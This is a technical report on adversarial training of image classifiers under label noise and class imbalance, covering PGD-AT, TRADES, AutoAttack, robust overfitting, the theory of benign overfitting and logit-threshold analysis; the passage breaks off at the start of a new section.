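# Adversarial training on imbalanced data with noisy labels: clean accuracy, robustness and logit adjustment

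## Adversarial training, label noise and class imbalance

Adversarial training is a method for making classifiers, mostly image classifiers, resistant to small malicious changes in their inputs. An ordinary neural network may correctly classify a photograph of a truck, then label it a frog after an attacker shifts its colour values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input changed within a small allowed distance to raise the model's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is. Adversarial training generates such examples against the model as it learns and trains it on them.

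Most research on adversarial training has used balanced datasets whose labels are treated as correct. The standard benchmark, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training photographs, exactly 5,000 for each of ten classes. In data from outside the benchmarks, annotators make mistakes and some classes are much rarer than others. *Omnipotent Adversarial Training in the Wild* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for handling both problems at once, Omnipotent Adversarial Training (OAT), in which one network learns to resist attacks while a second corrects the labels.

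### The min-max objective and the PGD attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is its label, and $\theta$ are the network's weights. The loss $L$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to $y$. The attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, and the condition under the inner maximum limits the change in each colour value to at most $\epsilon$.

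The inner problem is an attack that searches for the $\delta$ that raises the loss most, with the weights held fixed. The outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked images, which are held fixed while the weights change to lower the loss. Training alternates between the two for every batch of images. Both use the label $y$, so a wrong label can misdirect the attack as well as the weight update.

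Nobody knows how to solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

On CIFAR the usual settings are a radius $\epsilon$ of 8/255, a step $\alpha$ of 2/255, and 10 steps. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each can move up to 8 levels from its original value, 2 levels at a time. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original image. The attack starts at a random point within the allowed range, say 103. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to that value. If the gradient is positive, the attack adds 2, whatever the gradient's size, and the value becomes 105. Two more steps in the same direction take it to 107 and then 109, which is out of bounds, so the projection $\Pi$ brings it back to 108.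 If the gradient later turns negative, the attack subtracts 2 instead. All 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image are updated this way simultaneously. Ten steps of 2 cover 20 levels and the allowed range is 16 levels wide, so the attack can move a value from one end of the range to the other.

After the tenth attack step, the training procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images and updates the weights once. This takes eleven forward and backward passes per update, compared with one in ordinary training. The combined method is called PGD-AT.

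Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at an attacked image is the right one to follow when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, but neither condition holds for a real network. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead. The loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around the same image, the runs ended at very similar losses. A much better attack on the same image could still exist, but gradient-based search did not find one. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained with 7 PGD steps rather than 10, correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

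### TRADES and the price of robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the objective into two terms. Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$L(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. In the second, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's predicted probabilities for the attacked image $x'$ differ from those for the clean one. The weight $\beta$ sets how much that difference counts toward the loss. The original paper writes this weight as $1/\lambda$, but most later work, including *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026), uses $\beta$. A common value is $\beta = 6$. Unlike the PGD-AT attack,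 the attack inside TRADES does not use the label and only searches for an image that changes the prediction.

Increasing $\beta$ improves robustness but lowers accuracy on unmodified images. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced accuracy on unmodified images from 91.3% to 81.7%.

These data were balanced and no label noise had been added, so something else must explain the conflict. An attacked image is misclassified either because the model was already wrong about the clean image, or because the model was right but the image lay close enough to a decision boundary for the attack to push it across. Robust error is therefore the sum of clean error and boundary error. Reducing boundary error means moving boundaries away from the images, and sometimes the only way to do that is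 to misclassify some of them. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which points lie on a line and the correct class alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A perfect classifier makes no clean errors, but every point is within $\epsilon$ of a stripe's edge, so an attacker can flip every answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker, so its robust error is lower. Photographs of trucks and frogs are presumably not interleaved that finely, and for them the limits of the network probably matter more. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks which could learn the ordinary task predicted a single fixed class when trained against PGD. The trade-off is real on CIFAR-10, but its size depends on the model and the task. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify, the same increase in $\beta$ reduced clean accuracy by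 only a quarter of a percentage point.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. An attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists, so measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used and is an upper limit on the true figure. PGD-20, the 20-step version of PGD, is a common choice and takes relatively little compute.

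It can also be badly misleading. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks to almost nothing and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's logits (its raw class scores, before they become probabilities) by a large constant changes none of its decisions but can produce exactly this effect. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a stricter test, AutoAttack, from four attacks with fixed settings:

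- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step size, halving it when progress stalls
- the same algorithm on a loss that rescaling the logits does not affect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published non-random models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in 48 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 of them. One defence kept 89.5% accuracy against the first attack alone and 0% against the second. The plain PGD-AT model from Mądry's group dropped only from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%. Small PGD-20 gains from methods that change the logits are therefore doubtful until they are confirmed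 with AutoAttack.

Reported robustness also depends heavily on when in training it is measured. Longer training rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that it can reduce robustness in adversarial training, an effect called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, their model reached 56.8% robust accuracy under 10-step PGD shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even as its loss on the training images kept improving. Papers now commonly report both the best checkpoint, which has the highest robust accuracy during training, and the last. Setting one method's best checkpoint against another's last is not a fair comparison. Rice and colleagues found that the best checkpoint of PGD-AT matched the reported result of TRADES, and concluded that early stopping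 could match almost all the recent gains over PGD-AT.

Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set leaks test information into model selection. When Rice and colleagues chose on 1,000 held-out training images instead, they lost only 0.2 points. This result is less reassuring for noisy, imbalanced data than for clean, balanced data, because the held-out images would have the same label errors and class imbalance as the rest of the training set. Li and colleagues choose their best checkpoints by PGD-20 accuracy on the test set, so every method in their comparison uses information that a practitioner with only noisy data would lack.

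### Wrong labels

The noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong. To control it, experimenters take a dataset with trusted labels and corrupt some of them in one of two ways.

Symmetric noise replaces a label with one drawn uniformly at random from the other classes. Asymmetric noise replaces it with the label of one specific, similar class, which is closer to the mistakes people make. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues change truck labels to automobile, bird to airplane, deer to horse and cat to dog.

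Symmetric and asymmetric noise have different effects at the same rate. At a symmetric rate of 0.6, 40% of the truck pictures keep their label and each of the nine wrong labels gets under 7%, so "truck" remains by far the most common label among trucks. At an asymmetric rate of 0.6, most trucks are labelled "automobile". Li and colleagues define the rate over the whole dataset, but the four affected classes they name hold only 40% of a balanced CIFAR-10. If those four are the complete list, an overall rate of 0.6 is impossible, and the asymmetric figure must be the rate within the affected classes, which would make about 24% of all labels wrong.

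### Uneven class sizes

Li and colleagues define the imbalance ratio as the size of the smallest class divided by the size of the largest, so a balanced dataset has a ratio of 1 and lower ratios mean worse imbalance. Most other papers divide the largest by the smallest. For example, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, write 50 where Li and colleagues would write 0.02. The rest of this report uses Li and colleagues' definition.

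Long-tailed datasets have a few large "head" classes and many small "tail" classes. The standard artificial versions of CIFAR follow a recipe from Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*. Number the classes from 0 and keep $n_i\mu^i$ of the $n_i$ training images in class $i$, where $\mu$ is a constant between 0 and 1. For ten classes and a ratio of 0.1, $\mu$ is $0.1^{1/9}$, about 0.774, so each class is 23% smaller than the one before. Applying the formula in CIFAR-10's usual class order, and rounding down, gives these sizes:

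| Class | Images at ratio 0.1 | Images at ratio 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Automobile | 3,871 | 3,237 |
| Bird | 2,997 | 2,096 |
| Cat | 2,320 | 1,357 |
| Deer | 1,796 | 878 |
| Dog | 1,391 | 568 |
| Frog | 1,077 | 368 |
| Horse | 834 | 238 |
| Ship | 645 | 154 |
| Truck | 500 | 100 |
| Total | 20,431 | 13,996 |

At a ratio of 0.1, the recipe for creating imbalance removes nearly 60% of the training images, so a drop in accuracy relative to the full dataset reflects both the imbalance and the smaller number of images.

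Wrong labels also complicate the imbalance ratio, because it can be calculated from either the true classes or the labels. If 40% of the trucks in a balanced CIFAR-10 are mislabeled as automobiles, 3,000 images are labeled as trucks and 7,000 as automobiles. The ratio calculated from the labels is then 0.43, although the true ratio is 1.

Experimenters create the imbalance by shrinking classes in the training set only. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, leave the evaluation images unchanged, so CIFAR-10's test set keeps its 1,000 images per class. This lets them measure balanced error, the error rate averaged over classes with each counting equally. A test set with the same skew as the training data would hide failures on rare classes. At ratio 0.1, a model that never recognised a horse, a ship or a truck would lose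 under 10 percentage points of accuracy on a skewed test set, but 30 on the balanced one. Cao and colleagues mention fairness and transfer to new settings as reasons to care about rare classes. Logit adjustment, which corrects a model's logits by the logarithm of each class's share of the data, is also designed to reduce balanced error. Someone whose deployed system will meet the same skew as its training data might reasonably prefer plain accuracy on a test set with that skew.

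### How flawed real datasets are

Li and colleagues, drawing on a 2022 survey of learning with noisy labels, put real label noise at about 38.5% in Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing images, and around 20% in WebVision, a collection of images from the web. These rates can only be estimated because the datasets lack a correct label for every image. If accurate, they are close to the synthetic rates of 0.4 and 0.2 used in experiments. Experiments also use rates of 0.6 and 0.8 as stress tests, well above both estimates.

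For imbalance, by contrast, the synthetic settings are milder than real data. Cui and colleagues found that the largest class in iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of 8,142 categories from the natural world, is 500 times the size of the smallest. That is a smallest-to-largest ratio of 0.002, ten times more severe than the 0.02 at which several standard adversarial training methods already fail to converge in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

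## How wrong labels affect adversarial training

A model with a single input is enough to show how a wrong label spoils both the attack and the weight update in PGD-AT.

### A mislabelled point on a line

Suppose the negative class lies to the left of 0 on a number line and the positive class to the right. The model multiplies the input $x$ by a weight $w$ and predicts the positive class if the result is above 0. The label $y$ is −1 or +1, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-ywx})$. Let $w$ be 2, and let the attacker move a point by up to 0.5.

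Suppose a point at −1 belongs to the negative class. If its label is correct, the loss rises towards the right, so the attack moves the point to −0.5, closer to the boundary. The update then increases the model's confidence that −0.5 is negative. This is how adversarial training normally builds a safety margin around the data.

If the same point is wrongly labelled positive, the loss rises towards the left, so the attack moves the point to −1.5, deeper into its true class. The update then pushes the model to classify −1.5 as positive. Ordinary training pushes it to classify the original point, −1, as positive. The table gives the change in $w$ from one gradient step with a learning rate of 1. A larger $w$ means more confidence in the correct rule.

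| Label of the point at −1 | Training | Position at the update | Change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Ordinary | −1 | +0.12 |
| Correct | Adversarial | −0.5 | +0.13 |
| Wrong | Ordinary | −1 | −0.88 |
| Wrong | Adversarial | −1.5 | −1.43 |

One wrong label cancels the effect of about 7 correct ones in ordinary training and about 11 in adversarial training.

This model is too simple to memorise anything. A deep network can predict negative on most of the left side and positive in a small region around the mislabelled point. In ordinary training, that region only has to contain −1. In adversarial training, it has to cover everything from −1.5 to −0.5, because the attack will find any point in that range where the prediction is negative. A correctly labelled neighbour at −1.2 needs a negative prediction everywhere from −1.7 to −0.7. The two ranges overlap, so the network can't satisfy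 both requirements. Where correct neighbours outnumber wrong ones, the network usually fits the correct ones. Adversarial training therefore makes a wrong label more harmful at each update but also harder to memorise, and these two effects account for much of the apparently conflicting evidence on label noise.

Wrong labels in the attack step can reduce robustness even when the weight update uses the right labels. In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with flipped labels in the attack and correct labels in the update. As they raised the share of flipped labels from 5% to 50%, clean accuracy rose and AutoAttack accuracy fell. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, they found that attacks using the right label moved points to the decision boundary, while attacks using a wrong label moved them into the interior of their true class. The attacks with wrong labels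 produced images much like unmodified ones, so the network was in effect getting some ordinary training. Since clean accuracy rose when only the attack used wrong labels, the loss of clean accuracy under label noise must come mainly from wrong labels in the update.

*Combining Adversaries with Antiadversaries in Training* recommends reversing the attack for mislabelled examples, moving them in the direction that lowers their loss. On the number line, this would put the mislabelled point at −0.5 and reduce its pull on $w$ from 1.43 to 0.37. But someone first has to work out which labels are wrong.

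TRADES avoids the misdirected attack because its attack does not use the label. It would move the point at −1 towards the boundary whatever the label. A wrong label affects training only through the ordinary loss on the unmodified image, so one might expect TRADES to handle label noise better than PGD-AT.

### Losses on balanced data

It copes better on clean accuracy but worse on robustness. Li and colleagues trained both methods on balanced CIFAR-10 with increasing rates of symmetric noise. (Their results table is captioned as asymmetric noise, but its header and their discussion show that the noise is symmetric.) Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent.

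| Noise rate | PGD-AT, best | PGD-AT, last | TRADES, best | TRADES, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.92 / 47.83 | 84.44 / 41.90 | 82.88 / 48.63 | 82.84 / 46.45 |
| 0.2 | 79.90 / 46.83 | 78.10 / 32.78 | 79.89 / 45.56 | 78.40 / 40.76 |
| 0.4 | 74.80 / 44.88 | 73.09 / 32.44 | 76.95 / 42.40 | 73.47 / 31.72 |
| 0.6 | 66.97 / 40.70 | 64.21 / 32.65 | 72.66 / 37.62 | 64.54 / 18.06 |
| 0.8 | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence |

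When the noise rate rises from 0 to 0.6, the best PGD-AT checkpoint loses 16 points of clean accuracy but only 7 points of robust accuracy. The extra clean errors account for all of the lost robustness, because boundary error, the share of images that the model gets wrong only under attack, falls from 35.1% to 26.3%. The images that the model classifies correctly are no easier to attack at a noise rate of 0.6 than at 0.

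TRADES behaves differently at its last checkpoint, where its robust accuracy drops from 46.45% to 18.06% and its boundary error grows from 36.4% to 46.5%. This is probably because its first loss term is ordinary training on unmodified images, which lets the model fit a wrong label by predicting it only in a tiny region around the image. The second term penalises changes in prediction nearby, but it evidently does not remove all of these regions. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

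Label noise does more damage when there are more classes and fewer images in each. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images, raising the noise rate from 0 to 0.6 lowers the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD-AT from 24.76% to 17.86% at the best checkpoint and from 19.27% to 3.42% at the last. At a noise rate of 0.6, training to the end therefore loses most of the robustness reached at the best checkpoint.

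At lower noise rates, asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 is a little milder than symmetric noise. At a rate of 0.4, the best PGD-AT checkpoint has 76.22% clean and 45.59% AutoAttack accuracy. At 0.6, these drop to 51.83% and 35.01%. At that rate, most images in the affected classes have the wrong label, so a model that follows the majority learns the wrong answer for trucks, birds, deer and cats. Getting every image in these four of the ten classes wrong would lower clean accuracy from 83% to about 50%, close to the measured 51.83%.

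Neither method converges at a symmetric noise rate of 0.8, and *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same failure for PGD-AT. The correct label is still the most common at that rate, appearing on 20% of the images in a class, compared with 9% for each wrong label. OAT trains successfully on such data, so the labels must still contain enough information to learn from.

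### Why the last checkpoint suffers more

Networks tend to learn patterns that many images share before they memorise exceptions. Symmetric noise has no pattern, so a network can fit the wrong labels only by memorising individual images, which happens late in training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* tracked PGD-AT and TRADES at several noise rates and found that test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the noisy training labels. The best checkpoint comes from around that peak, many epochs of memorisation before the last checkpoint.

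*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) shows how fitting wrong labels harms robustness in a small experiment with ordinary training. The training set had 4,000 images, made by adding random pixel noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, and some of the labels were flipped. By iteration 20 the network separated the two digits well but had not fitted the flipped labels, and PGD found few adversarial examples. By iteration 160 it had fitted every label, and adversarial examples were much more common. Most of them lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class in the network's internal representation, so an attacker could in effect target the memorised mistakes.

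Wrong labels can reduce robustness with little effect on clean accuracy. With the strongest pixel noise, the error on unmodified test images stayed near zero over a range of label noise rates, while the error under attack jumped.

Ordinary robust overfitting accounts for part of the late decline. In experiments by Li and colleagues, PGD-AT loses 6 points of AutoAttack accuracy between its best and last checkpoints when the labels are correct, and 14 points when the noise rate is 0.2.

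### Theory: fitting noise creates vulnerability

Statisticians use the term "benign overfitting" for models that fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict well on new data. Sanyal and colleagues proved that such overfitting need not be benign under attack. Their theorem concerns two classes and a training set of $m$ independent examples in which each label flips with probability $\eta$. It makes three assumptions about the data:

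- There are $k$ balls of radius $\rho$ that together contain at least a share $c_1$ of the probability.
- Each ball contains at least $c_2/k$ of it, where $c_2 \le c_1$.
- All the points within a ball belong to the same true class.

Now take any classifier $f$ that fits all the training labels, and let $\mathcal{R}_{2\rho}(f)$ be the probability that an attacker who can move a new point by up to $2\rho$ finds a wrong prediction. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

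$$\mathcal{R}_{2\rho}(f) \ge c_1 \quad\text{if}\quad m \ge \frac{k}{\eta c_2}\log\frac{k}{\delta}.$$

In the proof, each training example has a probability of at least $\eta c_2/k$ of landing in a given ball with a flipped label. With $m$ this large, the probability that a particular ball receives no such example is at most $\delta/k$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every ball has one. The classifier fits the flipped label, so it misclassifies that point. Any two points in a ball of radius $\rho$ are at most $2\rho$ apart, so the attacker can move any new point in the ball onto the mislabelled one.

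The required dataset can be small. If the data form ten equal clusters, each small enough to fit in one ball, and 10% of labels are wrong, then 530 examples are enough for a 95% probability that every point is vulnerable.

Real photographs may not form tidy clusters of a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed that assumption. Choose any bounded, closed region $C$ of the input space, let $\mu(C)$ be its share of the probability, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. For every classifier that fits the training labels, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

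$$\mathcal{R}_{\rho}(f) \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\mu(C) \quad\text{if}\quad m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

If the region contains all the data, at least a quarter of new points are vulnerable.

This result is weak because $N$ can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal roughly calculate that the theorem would need about $10^{784}$ handwritten digits to account for an effect that experiments show with 50,000. They also proved that no better bound is possible without further assumptions. On a high-dimensional sphere, random points lie so far apart that a classifier can fit each wrong label inside a tiny region that almost no new point can reach with an adversarial perturbation. The theorem shows that harm is unavoidable with enough data, but it does not explain the harm in datasets of realistic size. That harm probably depends on how neural networks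 fit wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that networks make these regions much wider than necessary, especially in directions where there are no data, and they state a version of this claim as a conjecture.

Later theory supports this. In the setting of *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the adversarial risk of a model that overfits the noise grows without limit, even though the true function is robust.

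The type of noise also matters. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks until they fitted human annotators' labels for CIFAR-10, about 9% of which were wrong, and compared them with networks that had fitted random errors at the same rate. Random errors reduced robustness to PGD more than human errors did, and the network with human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the correct labels. Annotators mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few close neighbours, so memorising a wrong label makes fewer other images vulnerable. Experiments with symmetric noise may therefore exaggerate the harm from real label errors at the same rate. This comparison used ordinary training, though, and the results might differ for PGD-AT.

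### Adversarial training resists memorisation

These theorems all apply to models that fit every training label, but adversarial training often leaves some unfitted. In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared it with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at symmetric noise rates of 0.2 and 0.4. After 100 epochs, the network given ordinary training fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, while the adversarially trained network still fitted the correct ones much better. They also sampled 100 points close to each mislabelled image. The network was confident about these points after ordinary training but unsure after adversarial training. They attribute the difference to smoothing, in which attacked versions of the many correctly labelled images fill the space around a mislabelled one and prevent a small region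 from forming where the network predicts the wrong label.

They concluded that adversarial training is itself a kind of correction for noisy labels. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy was close to that of training without label noise. On CIFAR-10, the noisy labels still did some harm.

This seems to conflict with the large losses that Li and colleagues measured, but Zhu and colleagues based the claim on clean accuracy. For PGD-AT at a noise rate of 0.4, Li and colleagues also found that clean accuracy fell only slightly late in training, from 74.80% to 73.09%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 44.88% to 32.44%. Smoothing appears to protect clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 much better than robustness. It does not protect clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy at the same noise rate falls from 46.28% at the best checkpoint to 35.90% at the last.

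The resistance is also only partial. Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the 60,000 training labels in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training fitted all of the randomised labels. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 randomised labels would be wrong, since about one in ten lands on the right digit by chance, so the network must have fitted roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels.

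Resistance to memorisation also makes it harder to learn rare examples with correct labels. A dog of a rare breed and a cat labelled "dog" both look like exceptions to the dog class, and adversarial training tends to fit neither. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of very similar unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, that an ordinary network classified correctly and an adversarially trained one got wrong. They argue that failure to memorise such images accounts for part of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses even on well-labelled data.

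### Counting attack steps to find wrong labels

Zhu and colleagues used the smoothing effect to test label quality. For each training image, they counted the PGD steps needed to make the network's prediction differ from the given label. The mislabelled point at −1 on the number line scores 0, because the model's prediction already differs from its label. A typical, correctly labelled image may still be classified correctly after all ten steps.

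The usual test flags images with a high loss as possibly mislabelled. Zhu and colleagues found that the step count separated wrong labels from correct ones more cleanly than the loss did. The difference was greatest when they swapped 40% of the labels between neighbouring classes, where the losses of correctly labelled and mislabelled images overlapped heavily.

The training procedure then combined both measures, replacing an image's label with the network's own prediction when the image had a low step count and a high loss. The resulting model served as an annotator for new images that an attacker might have altered. With 20% label noise, it labeled attacked images correctly more often than plain PGD-AT did. For unattacked images, an ordinary network trained on clean labels was still the better annotator.

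Zhu and colleagues found that some correctly labelled images with odd shapes or confusing backgrounds also have low step counts, so a low count does not prove that a label is wrong. In a dataset with rare classes, a filter based on the count alone could remove some of the images most needed for training.

### When label noise helps

Some researchers add wrong labels on purpose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' main method, NoiLIn, starts with a correctly labelled dataset and flips a new random set of labels in each epoch. It increases the share of flipped labels whenever robust accuracy on held-out images starts to fall. This greatly reduced robust overfitting in PGD-AT and TRADES. With a large network and a stronger variant of TRADES that also perturbs the weights, NoiLIn raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 points while keeping AutoAttack accuracy at the same level.

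The benefit of flipping labels came from the weight update, since flipping them only in the attack had reduced robustness. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues flipped labels only in the update, robustness at the end of training improved as the flip rate rose to 30%. Higher rates, especially early in training, could stop the network from learning at all. NoiLIn avoids this by starting with a low flip rate.

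Redrawing the flips is what separates this from an ordinary noisy dataset. If an image has the same wrong label in every epoch, the network can memorise it. If the wrong label keeps changing, there is nothing stable to memorise. For flips in the update alone, the average loss over many epochs at a flip rate $\eta$ with $K$ classes is

$$-(1-\eta)\log p_y \;-\; \frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne y}\log p_j,$$

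where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$ and $y$ is the correct label. This is the loss for a soft label. With ten classes and a flip rate of 0.3, the target is 70% for the correct class and about 3% for each of the others. The network learns not to be too certain. Self-adaptive training and temporal ensembling, two methods that use the model's own predictions, also soften the labels.

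*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) gives a reason why less certain labels might be appropriate. Adversarial training gives an attacked image the same label as the original, but the attack may have made the image more ambiguous. Suppose the correct probabilities for an attacked image of a truck are 90% truck and 10% something else. Labelling every such image "truck" with full certainty then amounts, by the paper's definition, to at least 10% label noise, even if every original label was right.

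They proved a lower bound on this implicit noise $p_e$ for the idealised case in which the attacker knows the true label probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p_e \ge \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

$\epsilon$ is the attack radius, $n$ is the number of training images, and $q$ is the average true probability of the labels, which is lower for ambiguous images. $L$ limits how quickly the label probabilities change with the input, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of those probabilities. The bound rises as the images become more ambiguous, and it also rises with the radius while the radius is small. If the images are unambiguous, $q$ is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

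Nobody can observe the true label probabilities of an attacked photograph, so the evidence is indirect. Dong and colleagues attacked a set of CIFAR-10 images once and ran ordinary training on the fixed results. The network clearly overfitted when the attack radius was 16/255. It did not overfit on images with random Gaussian noise, even at 80/255, so changing the pixels is not enough to cause overfitting. In adversarial training, robust overfitting also decreased when they used a smaller attack radius or kept only the least ambiguous images. These results fit the theory well, though they do not show that ambiguity is the sole cause of robust overfitting.

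If copied labels are too certain, random flips help by moving the targets closer to the truth. Fixed errors in a dataset move the targets away from the truth, because they assign full certainty to the wrong class. Adding NoiLIn's flips to such a dataset would reduce the share of correct labels further. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did not claim that the flips help in this case, since they assumed a noise-free training set.

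Fixed label errors can also matter a great deal outside image classification. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for unusual events in surveillance video. Their dataset had labels only for whole videos, so they used another model to guess which frames were abnormal, then trained the detector adversarially on those guesses. The guesses contained many errors in the abnormal videos, and adversarial training on them alone was ineffective. It worked once they added artificial anomalies, which they made by distorting parts of normal videos, so they knew the correct label of every frame.

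## How uneven class sizes affect clean and robust accuracy

Uneven class sizes damage adversarial training even when every label is correct. A classifier can lower its average error by favouring the common classes, and training against an attacker strengthens this bias. An example with two classes on a number line shows why.

### A threshold between two classes

Suppose the positive class follows a normal distribution with its centre at $m$, and the negative class follows one with its centre at $-m$. Both have standard deviation $s$. The positive class is $K$ times as common, so the imbalance ratio is $1/K$. The classifier predicts positive to the right of a threshold $t$ and negative to the left. Its clean error is

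$$\frac{K}{K+1}\,\Phi\Big(\frac{t-m}{s}\Big)+\frac{1}{K+1}\,\Phi\Big(\frac{-t-m}{s}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The first term counts positive points that land to the left of the threshold, and the second counts negative points that land to the right.

Moving the threshold left rescues some positive points and loses some negative ones. At the best threshold these gains and losses balance, which happens where the two bell curves, weighted by class size, have the same height:

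$$K\,e^{-(t-m)^2/2s^2}=e^{-(t+m)^2/2s^2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log K=-2tm/s^2$, and therefore

$$t_{\text{clean}}=-\frac{s^2\log K}{2m}.$$

Now let an attacker move every point by up to $e$, with $e$ smaller than $m$. The worst move for a positive point is $e$ to the left, and for a negative point $e$ to the right. The classifier then faces the original problem with the centres at $m-e$ and $-(m-e)$, so

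$$t_{\text{robust}}=-\frac{s^2\log K}{2(m-e)}.$$

Both thresholds are 0 when the classes are the same size, because $K$ is then 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the sizes differ, the robust threshold lies further into the rare class than the clean threshold does, and the gap grows without limit as $e$ approaches $m$.

Take $m=s=1$, $e=0.5$ and $K=10$. The table gives accuracy in percent at three thresholds.

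| Threshold | Rare class, clean | Rare class, attacked | All points, clean | All points, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 69.1 | 84.1 | 69.1 |
| −1.15 (least clean error) | 44.0 | 25.7 | 93.5 | 88.8 |
| −2.30 (least robust error) | 9.6 | 3.6 | 91.7 | 91.0 |

Minimising robust error instead of clean error cuts clean accuracy on the rare class from about 44% to about 10%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" would be 90.9% accurate over all points, whether or not they are attacked, and the best robust classifier is 0.1 percentage points more accurate than that.

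Shifting the threshold from 0 to −2.30 does not make the rare class more robust. If each class counts equally, accuracy under attack is 69.1% at a threshold of 0 and only 51.7% at −2.30. Correcting for class size, for example with logit adjustment, would move the threshold back to 0.

An attack radius of half the distance $m$ doubles the threshold to −2.30. Without an attacker, the threshold would move that far only if the imbalance were a hundred to one instead of ten to one, so adversarial training at this radius in effect squares the imbalance.

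Undoing the bias also lowers the common class's accuracy more when there is an attacker. Moving the threshold from −1.15 to 0 lowers clean accuracy on the common class from 98.4% to 84.1%, while moving it from −2.30 to 0 lowers that class's accuracy under attack from 99.7% to 69.1%. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (2021) similarly proves that the harder classes are to separate, the wider the error gap between common and rare classes, and the more accuracy the common class loses when training gives extra weight to rare examples. Adversarially trained networks separate classes poorly, and the paper finds that giving the rare classes extra weight badly hurts performance on the common ones.

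### The trade-off holds for every classifier

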